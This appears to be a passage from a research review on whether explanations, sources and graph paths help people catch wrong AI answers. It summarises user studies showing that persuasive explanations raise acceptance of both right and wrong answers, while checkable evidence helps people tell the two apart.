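A good decision is to accept a right answer or reject a wrong one. If we measured only acceptance, the persuasive explanation would rank highest, because people accept 86 answers with it and 76 with the source. The persuasive explanation also improves decisions overall, because the system is usually right and people agree with it more often. But with that explanation people catch only six of the 20 mistakes, compared with ten when they see no explanation.

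*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several experiments that found the pattern in the second row, in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right. In one of the best known, a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as people. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's advice, including when it was wrong, and they did no better than participants who saw the advice alone.

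In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered factual questions using a language model's responses, some of which contained explanations, links to web pages, or both. According to the summary in *PaperTrail* (2026), explanations tended to make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources that people could check reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. People also took inconsistencies within a response as a sign that it was unreliable.

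Kim and colleagues' study is the most relevant evidence for choosing between a path that a model writes and one that a system retrieves. StaR-KVQA's arrows have no links, so they would probably affect readers as an explanation does. A path of stored triples could affect readers more as a source does if each triple linked to a page. But the study tested web links, and readers may find a chain of category names harder to judge than an ordinary web page.

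### Whether people open the evidence

The sources behind an answer can help only people who look at them. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on fact-checking with AI, notes that few people did so in some earlier studies.

People can behave differently when their task is to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes an experiment by Warren and colleagues in which participants judged a model's verdicts on factual claims and could open two passages of evidence for each claim. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both passages every time, and only three never opened any.

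These participants were no more likely to rely too much on the model when they saw explanations than when they saw none. Their comments suggest this was because many used the passages to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. That would fit the earlier results if explanations do most harm when people have nothing to check them against. But people who know they are in a fact-checking experiment are probably more careful than someone who wants a quick answer about a photograph.

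*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) comes closest to testing a visible path from evidence to answer. Participants recruited online judged a chatbot's claims about event sequences, which are records of events in the order they happened. Some saw citations that led to the steps of the analysis and their results, some saw the program code, and some saw neither.

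Compared with no explanation, the citations led people to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate, so they helped people tell the two apart. People also rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations' readable steps than with the code, even though code is a complete record of a computation. The experiment measured only ratings of accuracy, so it doesn't show how often people would have acted on a false claim.

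### What people rated in graph explanations

Researchers studying explanations drawn from graphs have mostly asked people how they felt about them. Shekarpour and colleagues added explanations to a pipeline that turns questions into queries on DBpedia. For "Did Tesla win a nobel prize in physics?", the user might learn that one component had matched "Tesla" to the entry for Nikola Tesla and that another had failed to find the relation.

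Eighty people rated ten questions and their results, first without explanations and then with them. With explanations, they agreed more strongly that the answer was justified, that they understood the process, that they felt involved and that they would accept the system in future. But everyone saw the version with explanations second, so some of the rise may have come from seeing the same questions again. Some of the ten questions had wrong or missing answers, and nobody asked participants to pick these out. If explanations also made people more willing to accept the wrong answers, that would be a bad result.

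The explanations were also better than a real user could have expected. The system used a classifier to report each step as a success, a failure or a mistake, using only features of the question, such as its length and first word. The classifier was right 64% of the time for the component that identifies entities, 60% for the one that finds relations and 49% for the one that builds the query. For the survey, Shekarpour and colleagues chose questions on which it had been right.

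*Generating Natural Language Explanations for Visual Question Answering Using Scene Graphs* (Ghosh, Burachas and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that explains a neural network's answers to questions about images. The program uses a scene graph, which lists the objects in a picture and how they relate to one another. When the network answered that a photograph showed a living room, the program found the parts of the picture the network had given most attention and looked them up in the scene graph. It could then justify the answer in a sentence that listed a sofa with pillows, a lamp and a table.

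Ghosh and colleagues had four members of their research group rate explanations for about 220 questions for relevance. Explanations that used the network's attention scored higher than ones chosen by a language model alone on 52% of questions, and lower on 28%. They took this to mean that people were more satisfied with explanations tied to the network's own processing. But the network had answered from the image and never received the scene graph, so it may not have recognised the sofa that the explanation mentions. These relevance ratings also don't show whether the explanation would help anyone notice that the room was really a hotel lobby.

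Nasir and colleagues had 17 volunteers compare bare results with results that included evidence, but measured only which they preferred. They have prepared a study of whether the evidence helps people find errors, but have not yet run it. Raman and colleagues had raters judge whether altered paths made sense and were relevant, but the raters did not have to find a wrong answer.

None of these studies asked people to judge whether a multimodal model's answer about a picture was right when they were also shown a graph path. Results from text may not apply to pictures, because an error about a picture can occur before the path begins. If a detector mistakes a zebra for a giraffe, every stored fact on the path to zoology will still match an encyclopaedia. People have to look at the photograph to catch the mistake, and a list of true facts could make that seem unnecessary.
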